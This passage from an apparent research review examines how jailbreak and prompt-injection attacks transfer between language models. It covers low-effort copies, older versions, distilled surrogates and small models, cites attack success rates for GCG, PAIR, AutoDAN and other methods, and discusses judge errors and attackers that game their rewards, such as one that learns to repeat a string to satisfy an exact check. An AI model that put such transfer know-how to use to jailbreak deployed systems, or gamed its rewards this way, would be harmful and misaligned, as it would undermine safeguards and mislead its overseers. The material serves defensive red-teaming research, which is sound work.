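A low-effort copy can mislead badly in either direction. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 113 of the 300 attacks worked at low effort and none did at medium, so the low-effort copy's surrogate precision was zero for these attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one attacker's success rate rose from 59% at low effort to 91% at medium. At least 32 of its 100 attacks therefore failed at low effort and worked at medium, and training on the low-effort copy would have given them no reward. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some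 of the changes, but probably not differences this large.

These attackers had not adapted to either Gemini model. An attacker trained on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at low effort might find attacks that also work at medium effort, but its success at low effort would not be evidence that it had.

### Older versions of the target

An older version of the target is also closely related to it but has different weights, and even checkpoints from a single training run can have their own weaknesses. As Wang and colleagues' early-passing attacker trained against the latest KataGo, its win rate against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%. That checkpoint was not robust, since without search it lost every game to an opponent that played random moves. Attacks that beat the latest version therefore often failed on an older and generally weaker one, which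 is a failure of containment. An attack that worked on a very early checkpoint also did not transfer well to later ones.

Attacks transferred better between consecutive releases of a language model. Yin and colleagues trained their Terra attacker further on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, then tested it on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection. The extra training raised ASR@10 on the newer version from 22.0% to 73.9%, compared with 82.3% on the version used in training. They did not give an attacker the same amount of extra training on an unrelated model, so some of the gain may come from additional practice in general.

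### What shared weights preserve

The attacks on KataGo suggest that extra computation removes an attack when the program can discover its consequences in time. KataGo's search relies on the same network that misjudges the rings, so looking at more positions mostly repeats the mistake until the search reaches the capture itself. The early-passing trick was much easier to correct because a few visits were enough to show that passing lost the game.

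Something similar may happen in language models. A little reasoning may be enough to reject an injected instruction that plainly conflicts with the user's request. But if a model mistakes the instruction for part of the request, further reasoning may build on that error. Reasoning also gives the injected text more chances to influence the result, which might explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became easier to attack.

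Quantised copies store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. As with low-effort copies, a developer needs to know whether they are easier to attack than the target and whether their failures match the target's. For a low-effort copy, the developer can check both by sending the same attacks to the model at each effort setting. If the developer raised the effort in stages, as Wang and colleagues did with search, attacks that work only at low effort would also stop earning reward. But Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search through 17 levels, mostly by doubling it, whereas effort settings offer only a few steps. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one step from low to medium effort eliminated every successful attack.

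## Which models share weaknesses

Training an attacker on a different model is worth doing only if that model shares weaknesses with the target. Most studies of this take finished attacks from one model, the source, and replay them on another. This is simpler than training an attacker because the attacks stay fixed, but it still shows which models fail on the same inputs.

### Early claims of universal transfer

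*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a string of text, often meaningless, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. A universal string works on many requests, and a transferable one works on models it wasn't made on. Strings made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam et al., 2026).

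Reports of failed transfer soon followed, including *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024). *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes failed attempts to find images that would jailbreak several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

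The image failures may have a cause that doesn't apply to text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts that input into. For example, suppose one network multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, while another multiplies x by QA and then by BQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. Both compute BAx, so a change to the input has the same effect on both. But adding δ to the numbers between the two steps changes the first network's output by Bδ and the second's by BQ⁻¹δ, which may be completely different.

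Text is like the shared input x, but each vision-language model converts images into internal numbers in its own way, so an image attack behaves more like a change made between the steps. The later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that such attacks transfer only when the models' internal geometries correlate. Text jailbreaks did transfer well between vision-language models, so the failure of image attacks to transfer is weak evidence against text transfer. But real models don't compute identical functions, and the argument can't be used to predict how often a text attack will transfer between them.

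### Similarity and attack strength

Angell and colleagues tried to predict attack transfer between text models from how strong an attack is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent ordinary prompts. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts combined 313 harmful requests with 33 existing jailbreak techniques, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

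An attack's strength is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is the highest of the ten scores. An attack that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals therefore has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The two measures roughly correspond to ASR@1 and ASR@10. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. If G and G′ are the sets of all prompt-neighbour links in two models, the similarity of the models is

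|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two models that agree on 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours score 0.28. Unrelated models would agree on about one neighbour in 100 by chance and score 0.005.

They then measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicts whether it beats the target. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that beats the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

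No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so high similarity was a more reliable guide to AUROC than low similarity. The two were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, forming 15 pairs, four of them within a single family. Models from one family probably share training data and methods as well as representations, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these makes attacks carry over. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would on new models.

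AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attacks beat a robust target, and those 10 are spread evenly among the 500 attacks that are strongest on the source. The AUROC is about 0.98, but only 2% of those 500 attacks work on the target. Strength on the source is a good guide to which attacks to try first, even though nearly all of them will fail.

The similarity measure also requires access to the target's internal representations, so outsiders can't calculate it for a closed model.

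### Training the surrogate on the target's answers

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself makes attacks transfer by using distillation to make models more similar. They fine-tuned a source model, the student, to imitate a target from another family, the teacher. In the three pairs they tried, Qwen-2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, Qwen-2.5-7B learned from Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.2-3B learned from the original Qwen-2.5-7B.

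Angell and colleagues trained each student for one pass on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Such training can weaken a model's safeguards, so they mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. They never sent the teacher a harmful request for this training.

Similarity rose sharply at first and then levelled off. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models had already learned from the same data or from each other.

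Angell and colleagues then took the attacks whose strength on the student passed a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher, which gives a graded version of surrogate precision. Distillation raised this average in all three pairs at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. They also used GCG to create new attacks on each student, and these worked better on the teacher when the student had been through distillation.

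This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares each student with the same model before it learned from the teacher. The student's architecture and original training data didn't change, so they can't explain the improvement. The student also learned nothing directly about how the teacher responds to harmful requests, yet it became a better surrogate for attacks on the teacher.

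The extra refusals may instead have made the student more robust, so that only better attacks passed the strength threshold. Those attacks might work on more models in general, which would raise the average even if the student had become no more like its teacher. Training a second student on a different model's answers, with the same refusals, would help show which explanation is right. If imitation is responsible, attacks on that student should improve less against the original target. The June 2025 paper reports no such control. It does report that transfer didn't follow the similarity curves closely during training, possibly because the similarity measure covers only one layer.

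Angell and colleagues later published a version titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* at the ICLR conference (2026). Its abstract describes transfer as a consequence of aligned representations rather than "a fragile byproduct of safety training".

Distillation could suit a developer who can only query the target, since ordinary questions are less likely than attacks to get an account banned. But imitation doesn't determine how robust the surrogate will be, so a distilled model could still be too hard for a new attacker to beat. Angell and colleagues didn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning on a distilled student, so their results don't show whether the extra transfer would persist after long training against that single model.

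### Attacks that overfit to one model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute failed transfer to the attacks instead. They argue that an attack can overfit to how the source model weighs different parts of its input. To measure this weighting, they had a model predict a prompt's intent, removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and recorded how much the prediction changed.

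In a worked example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 58% of the weight to the two words that revealed a request's harmful intent. A GCG string took 63% of the weight and left those two words with 15%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same string took only 35%, and the two words got 26%. Lin and colleagues think this is why the larger model could still recognise the request and refuse. Swapping the two halves of the string also reduced its weight on the original model, from 63% to 40%, so its effect depended on the order of its parts as well as on the model.

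They also took attacks made on Llama-2-7B-Chat and replayed them on six other models. The table compares the success rates of GCG and PAIR, in per cent, on the 520 requests in AdvBench. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the source model's replies.

| Target | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3 | 79.6 |
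| Mixtral | 96.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 85.6 |
| o1-preview | 43.3 | 72.1 |

GCG's strings almost never worked on the two Llama models, even though the strings came from a model in the same family. PAIR's readable attacks were much less sensitive to the choice of target, but its figures overstate its success because Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The replies to PAIR averaged only 1.3 to 2.5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

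Their own method, PiF, rewords the request instead of adding a long string. Its total difference in token weights between source and target was about a seventh of GCG's. Part of that reduction comes from PiF's attacks being short, since the total adds up differences over every token. But length isn't the only factor, because PAIR had a smaller total than GCG across AdvBench, even though in the worked example PAIR added 130 tokens and GCG added 19.

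PiF succeeded at least 93% of the time against all six targets, but it needed about three queries on average, so these rates reflect retries as well as transfer. Against GPT-4, its rate fell from 97.7% to 63.6% when an additional GPT-4 check had to confirm that the answer was harmful.

The two explanations are compatible. Angell and colleagues mostly varied how alike the models were, while Lin and colleagues varied how narrowly the attack depended on one of them. They seem to disagree about attacks that are strong on the source model. Angell and colleagues treat that strength as a sign that an attack will transfer, while Lin and colleagues blame the optimisation that produces it for poor transfer. They probably differ because most of the 33 techniques Angell and colleagues tested existed before the experiment and weren't tuned to each source, so strength on the source was a reasonable measure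 of a technique's general quality.

Training an attacker on a surrogate, as Wen and colleagues did using only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, makes its attacks strong against that surrogate whether or not they work on other models. Strength against the surrogate is therefore more useful for choosing among attacks that predate the surrogate than among attacks trained on it.

Transfer also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One is how strongly the request, without the suffix, activates the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse harmless prompts when added and suppresses refusal of harmful ones when subtracted. A surrogate may therefore predict the target well on some kinds of request and badly on others.

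### Close relatives with different safety training

Two models can share nearly all their weights and still be vulnerable to different attacks. *Snare* (2026) defends a model against searches for adversarial strings by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. Strings optimised on the original models worked well on those models but never worked on the defended versions, in any of three model families. Strings optimised on the defended versions hardly worked on the originals either.

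The original and defended models probably represent harmless prompts in much the same way, though *Snare* doesn't report Angell and colleagues' similarity measure. If they do, they would be an exception to the finding that very similar models never had weak transfer. The defence was deliberately designed against one kind of attack, so the result doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning would do. But it is a reason not to trust a surrogate just because it shares the target's base model.

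In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) developed attacks on Llama-2-7B for 50 harmful requests and replayed them on much larger models. The attacks transferred least to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, less than to any GPT model they tested. Hermes 3, which another developer fine-tuned from the same 405-billion-parameter base without safety in mind, did not show this resistance.

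A transfer rate depends on how easy the target is to attack, as well as on what it shares with the source. In Lin and colleagues' test, GCG's strings succeeded against Vicuna-13B 92.3% of the time. Boreiko and colleagues included Vicuna-13B as a baseline because of its poor safety performance, so the high rate may be due more to that weakness than to the model's resemblance to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Which way attacks carry over

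*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between four open models, using an evolutionary search instead of training an attacker. A language model writes an invented conversation that ends in the harmful request, a judge scores the target's reply from 0 to 5, and the search tends to reuse high-scoring attempts as examples for new ones. The search had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and a score of at least 4 counted as success.

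Within ten attempts, the search succeeded on 100% of requests against Qwen3-8B, 96% against Llama-3.1-70B, 76% against GPT-OSS-20B and 40% against GPT-OSS-120B. The table lists the models in that order, from least to most robust, and shows how often (in per cent) the attacks found on each model worked on the other three.

| Attacks found on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
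|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92 | – | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82 | 70 | – | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 46 | 72 | – |

In all six pairs, attacks carried over better from the more robust model to the less robust one. They worked 72% of the time on average in that direction and 20% in the other.

Much of this difference may reflect how easy the weaker models are to beat. Qwen3-8B complied with 32.6% of harmful requests even without an attack, while GPT-OSS-120B complied with none. Comparing attacks on the same target is a fairer test of the source model. The attacks from GPT-OSS-120B did worst of the three sets against both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Against Llama-3.1-70B, even attacks from the much weaker Qwen3-8B were more successful.

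The attacks from GPT-OSS-120B did best only against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, and the best attacks on GPT-OSS-120B came from GPT-OSS-20B. In these results, model family seems to matter at least as much as the source model's robustness. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues recommend using larger open models to search for broadly transferable attacks, but the results only partly support this.

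The table can also help a developer choose a surrogate for GPT-OSS-120B. Surrogate precision, in the last column, is 2% for Qwen3-8B, 6% for Llama-3.1-70B and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. The bottom row shows containment, the share of attacks found on GPT-OSS-120B that also beat each candidate. About half of those attacks fail on Llama-3.1-70B, so a developer who trained on it would have given them no reward. GPT-OSS-20B is the best of the three on both measures, even though three-quarters of the attacks found on it fail on the target.

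These figures are rough. They are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attacks per source. If so, the 24% represents 12 successes out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The search also reached a score of 4 on only 45 requests against GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the attacks in the bottom row may never have succeeded against that model.

Cai and colleagues tested a much larger gap between models. They made jailbreaks on three large models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, and replayed them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely. When they sampled 20 replies from a small model for each GCG attack, some attacks drew many unsafe replies and others drew none, so containment can fail even when the surrogate is tiny. (Such a small model may also be unable to write the harmful answer.)

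Partial transfer was enough to build a defence. The small models almost never gave unsafe replies to harmless prompts, so Cai and colleagues block a prompt if more than 15% of a small model's 20 draft replies are unsafe. On average, this missed 32.4% fewer attacks than a filter that reads only the prompt. But a small model may answer a harmful request with or without a jailbreak, so comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the jailbreak itself. Replaying the same requests without the jailbreaks would show this.

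### Forty attacks on closed models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 attacks that had scored the maximum of 5 on GPT-OSS-120B and replayed them unchanged on five closed models.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Score of 0 (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
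| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

The high attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini fits the finding in *Climbing the Hill* that it failed as a first training target, since beating such an easy model is little evidence that an attack is good. The contrast between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is more interesting, but how far it generalises depends on how the 40 attacks were chosen.

The 40 attacks were fewer than 2% of the attempts the search produced. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report how many requests had reached the maximum score after 10, 50 and 100 attempts, and those figures imply about 2,200 to 3,300 attempts in total. The 70% is therefore the surrogate precision of the very best attacks, and a typical attempt by the same attacker would do much worse against GPT-5.

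Selection also favours easier requests. The search never reached a score of 5 on 14 of the 50 requests, so these should be missing from the test. If GPT-5 resisted all 14, the attack success rate against it over the full set would be about 50% instead of 70%. The exact mix of requests is unclear because the other 36 should have yielded 36 attacks, not 40, so some requests may appear more than once.

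The comparison between companies is even more sensitive to selection. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, and the search kept only attacks that worked on GPT-OSS-120B, so it excluded any that would beat Claude but not GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge in both the search and the replay, so any kind of reply it overrates could inflate the results at both stages. But a shared developer can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash resisted the attacks no better than GPT-5.

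With 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance for attacks of this kind. It is much less clear under a stricter standard. Seven attacks earned the maximum score on GPT-5 and three did on Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference of one success between the two Claude models is also far too small to show which is more robust. (The scores listed for GPT-5 add up to 39 attacks, but one missing result would hardly change its rate.)

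The intervals also assume independent attacks, but these all came from one search and all used an invented conversation. If Claude was trained to resist such conversations, that one defence could have stopped most of the 40 attacks. That would fit the 26 outright refusals from Claude Opus 4.7. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in safety training, which is plausible, but a search run directly against Claude might find other weaknesses that these attacks didn't test.

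How well attacks transfer between models from the same developer can depend on the kind of attack. Shilov and colleagues trained attackers on versions of GPT-OSS-20B, and the resulting prompt injections never worked on GPT-5. The source model was also smaller and the training method was different, so the kind of attack may not be the only reason for the failure. Even so, a developer choosing a surrogate for prompt injections shouldn't rely on how well jailbreaks transfer from it.

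## Missing abilities and errors in scoring

Even when a surrogate has much the same safety training as the target, its rewards can mislead the attacker. A less capable surrogate may be unable to follow an attack that would work on the target, so the attacker gets no reward for it. The judge can also reward answers that are incoherent, harmless or irrelevant to the goal.

### Attacks that need a capable model

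In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two explanations for why jailbreaks work. Safety training can conflict with a model's other objectives, such as following instructions, or it can fail to cover kinds of input that the model otherwise handles well, such as encoded requests and rare languages. A model that can't read such input is safe from these attacks only because it lacks that ability.

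To succeed, an attack has to get through two steps:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies | understands)

Suppose a surrogate understands an encoded request 10% of the time and complies with 80% of the requests it understands, for a success rate of 8%. The target understands 95% and complies with 30% of those, for a success rate of 28.5%. A plainly worded attack, which both models always understand, succeeds 60% of the time on the surrogate and 2% on the target. The target complies less often than the surrogate with both kinds of request when it understands them, but training on the surrogate would favour the plain attack because it earns 7.5 times as much reward as the encoded one. A developer would then conclude that the target is far more robust than it is.

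The best evidence that this happens comes from small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters with 12 kinds of attack on 70 harmful questions. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three sizes of one model. AutoDAN's attacks are long and elaborate, and a plain request is undisguised.

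| Model | Plain request | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 52.9 | 34.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 44.3 | 61.4 |

The three models complied with plain requests about equally often, so a difference in caution probably doesn't explain why AutoDAN worked so much better on the larger ones. An attacker that trained on the smallest model would learn that elaborate attacks are useless. Similarly, the two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of plain requests, but a multi-turn attack that approaches its goal gradually succeeded only 1% and 9% of the time.

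Wang, He and colleagues checked whether the small models had understood the attacks by having another model rate the relevance of their answers. The families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, and also showed the largest drop in relevance from plain requests to jailbreaks. Across all 59 models, size had almost no correlation with average attack success (0.11), but larger models were more vulnerable to AutoDAN (0.44) and to another attack built on a long written template (0.50).

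The pattern also appears in larger models. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attack methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and five worked better on the larger one. Success rose from 46.0% to 64.3% for requests hidden in computer code, from 16.3% to 23.0% for encoded requests, and from 54.5% to 89.3% for ASTRA's own method, which builds a library of strategies from its successes and failures. It fell from 28.0% to 11.3% for handwritten prompts with random changes. The judge counted only answers with a perfect score of 10, so the smaller model may sometimes have understood and complied but answered too poorly to count. An attacker using that judge would get no reward whether the model failed to understand the request or answered it poorly.

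*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current Claude models answer harmless science questions placed inside a jailbreak. Over 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when thinking at maximum effort. In a check of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Because the questions were harmless, the results show whether a model can work through a jailbreak, not whether it would refuse. They suggest that Haiku would be a poor surrogate for Opus on encoded attacks. Extended thinking also reduced the loss considerably, so a copy of the target run at low effort might miss some of these attacks too.

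Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that add more text to a request reduce the model's accuracy more (a correlation of 0.69). A less capable surrogate may therefore lead an attacker to favour short, simple attacks, even if the target is more vulnerable to long ones.

### Evidence that capable models are harder to attack

Several studies find that more capable models are more robust overall. Panfilov and colleagues found this when they judged each target by the highest success rate that any of their attackers achieved against it. Four early Llama models were more robust than their capability predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) found that jailbreaks usually work better on small models than on large ones. OpenAI took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other GPT models, and *GPT-Red* reports that they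 succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) measured effort instead, because its attack eventually beat all 40 models tested. The attack needed about 2 rounds of optimisation to beat the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 56 to beat the 32-billion-parameter version. But some large models were easier to beat than smaller ones.

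Newer models aren't always more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on two kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against the newest, Fable 5.1, and 2.72% against Fable 5. A single persuasive message, with no search or feedback, succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.42% against Fable 5.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because most of the earlier results combine many attacks or report only the most successful. A target can be more robust than the surrogate on average and still be more vulnerable to one category of attack. Tests on a less capable surrogate miss vulnerability to attacks that require abilities the surrogate lacks. Even *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, which found small models easier to jailbreak, noted that TinyLlama and MobiLlama did badly on direct requests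 but much better against jailbreaks.

A degraded copy should largely avoid this problem, since fine-tuning can remove a model's caution with little loss of ability. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured this loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, for eight ways of getting around safety training. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was close to zero for fine-tuning and over 90% for some attacks that reword the request. Heavier fine-tuning can still damage a copy, and a sharp rise in the First Inverse Rate may indicate such damage.

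### Answers that only look like successes

A model can agree to a harmful request and then write nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues therefore scored how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of that work, many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary requests. Yan and colleagues (2025) later found that many apparently successful jailbreaks contained made-up information and posed no real threat.

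Weak surrogates could produce more of these empty successes. A less capable model may repeat itself or lack the knowledge to answer, and fine-tuning on compliant answers may teach a degraded copy to begin by agreeing, whatever follows. Wang, He and colleagues measured repetition in the answers that their judge had counted as successful jailbreaks. For most of the weaker model families, more than 40% of phrases were repeats, and for one of them about 80% were, compared with less than 5% for two larger models. The judge still gave the repetitive answers full credit.

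*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the judges' errors more directly, using human labels for 6,642 answers from four models. Judges were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers. Neither study compared a target with a degraded copy of itself or tracked the errors during an attacker's training, so how much a weakened surrogate adds to these errors is still unknown.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance overall. But the researchers had kept only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. They also labelled an answer harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. By StrongREJECT's stricter standard, the judges would probably have wrongly marked even more attacks as successful.

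In the same study, human readers didn't consistently find the answers more harmful as several attacks were optimised. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the lowest rate after a correction for false successes. With that many attempts, an attack can be scored as successful because the judge makes a mistake on one of them. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

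### Why judge errors matter most when successes are rare

*ATTCK-R* (2026) gives a formula for how errors change a measured success rate. If the judge wrongly passes a share α of failures and misses a share β of successes,

reported ASR = (1 − β) × true ASR + α × (1 − true ASR)

The researchers compared their judge with human labels on 279 answers. The judge passed 15 of 157 failures (α = 9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 successes (β = 14.8%). Applying these error rates to different true success rates gives the following results.

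| True ASR | Reported ASR | Share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 8% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 90% |

Against a target that the attacker never beats, about 55% of groups of eight would still contain a false success, and GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as a real one. The rate would probably be lower against a target that refuses outright, since such refusals are easy to judge. But even a good judge's errors can account for every recorded success against a very robust model. When OpenAI reran a set of human-written injections on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a human check showed was a mistake.

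This favours using surrogates. If attacks on the surrogate succeed half the time, 90% of the rewarded attempts are real successes against it. Even if the surrogate's poorer answers doubled the rate of false successes, the figure would still be 82%. But the advantage can shrink during training if the attacker over-optimises against the judge as well as the surrogate.

Judge errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong surrogate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a rule-based judge scored attack success at 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a judge that assessed the content of the answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A developer using the rule-based scores to find an easier model to train on would have picked Llama-3.1-8B for a weakness it didn't have.

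### Rewarding the wrong thing at a bank

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia examined false rewards in a working system. They trained an attacker against the filters that protect a financial-services model. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rated how well the target kept to its policy, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward was 1 minus that score. Early manual checks had shown that the rewards overstated how often attacks got through.

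One failure was in the attacks themselves, in a task where the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal data, such as a phone number, past a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector doesn't find the data because it isn't there, and a naive reward counts this as a success. The bank's system already withholds the reward unless the exact value appears in the attack. But this check can also reject an attack that disguises the value, even if a reader could still recover it.

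Liu, Kemik and colleagues tested better checks on 800 examples written by attackers. An earlier language-model check had accepted 13.5% of the examples that lacked the right data and rejected 11.0% of those that contained it. With TypeSafe Jev, a model built to make decisions rather than write text, these errors fell to 2.5% and 3.0%. Another method, which turned the text into an image and transcribed it, accepted only 5.0% of the invalid examples but rejected 19.0% of the valid ones, which is a serious loss for an attacker when successes are rare.

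The other failure was that the scorer, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes recorded a success when the target did something undesirable but the attack was aimed at a different policy. The researchers found these cases by looking for recorded successes where Opus's explanation suggested a mismatch. One researcher then read the goal, the success criterion and the target's answer in each case, and confirmed that all 274 were false successes. Because the researchers searched specifically for such cases, the number doesn't show how common the error is.

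Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81.4%). On a general set of recorded conversations, however, it also rejected about a third of the attacks that Opus had counted as successes. Some of those rejections may have been correct, but the researchers had no independent labels to show how many. They also trained a small model, Laya, on about 48,500 of Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. A model trained this way may well repeat Opus's mistakes, and the researchers report no result for Laya on the 274 false successes.

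Liu, Kemik and colleagues did all of this on recorded data and never trained an attacker with the improved checks. Their results show which attacks would lose their reward, but not whether the attacker would improve. The effect on training could be large, because the system moves on to less specific goals as successes accumulate, so false successes also influence what the attacker practises next. A badly weakened surrogate might make credit for the wrong goal more common, since it could break several policies in one answer.

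### Graded and verifiable rewards

When the goal is to make an agent use a forbidden tool, a program can check whether the agent did so. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker to talk a Qwen2.5-32B agent into actions it would normally refuse. An attempt counted as a success only if the software environment confirmed that the agent had made the right tool calls or leaked the right data. Half of the training used an easier surrogate, the same agent without an instruction to be vigilant about security.

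They added a graded score of up to 1, with a language model judging how coherent the attacker's strategy was. Before penalties for refusals and gibberish, a failed attempt with a perfect strategy score could earn as much reward as a success with a strategy score of zero. On 41 difficult tasks that the attacker hadn't trained on, success rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% with the graded score and 58.5% without it. The verifiable reward alone was therefore enough for most of the improvement. But the untrained attacker already succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts on each training task, so the result may not apply to a target that the attacker never beats before training.

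Even when success is verifiable, a good attack gets no reward if the agent can't carry it out. Nellessen and Kachman reduced this problem by making 100 attempts at each task and training only on tasks where explicit refusals accounted for more than half of the failures. This removes tasks the agent can't do, but training can still include attacks that the agent can't understand.

An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the attacker could choose both the words the model had to produce and the prompt around them. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score without showing whether the defence worked.

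Harmful text is harder to check by program, so developers usually need a graded score or a judge's verdict. For GPT-Red, OpenAI uses programs to check many of the direct prompt injections and a rubric to score jailbreaks by how close the target's answer is to the most harmful one possible. *GPT-Red* describes two filters that stop the attacker from gaming this rubric. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to reformat it, and the other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

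### When a denser score comes from the target
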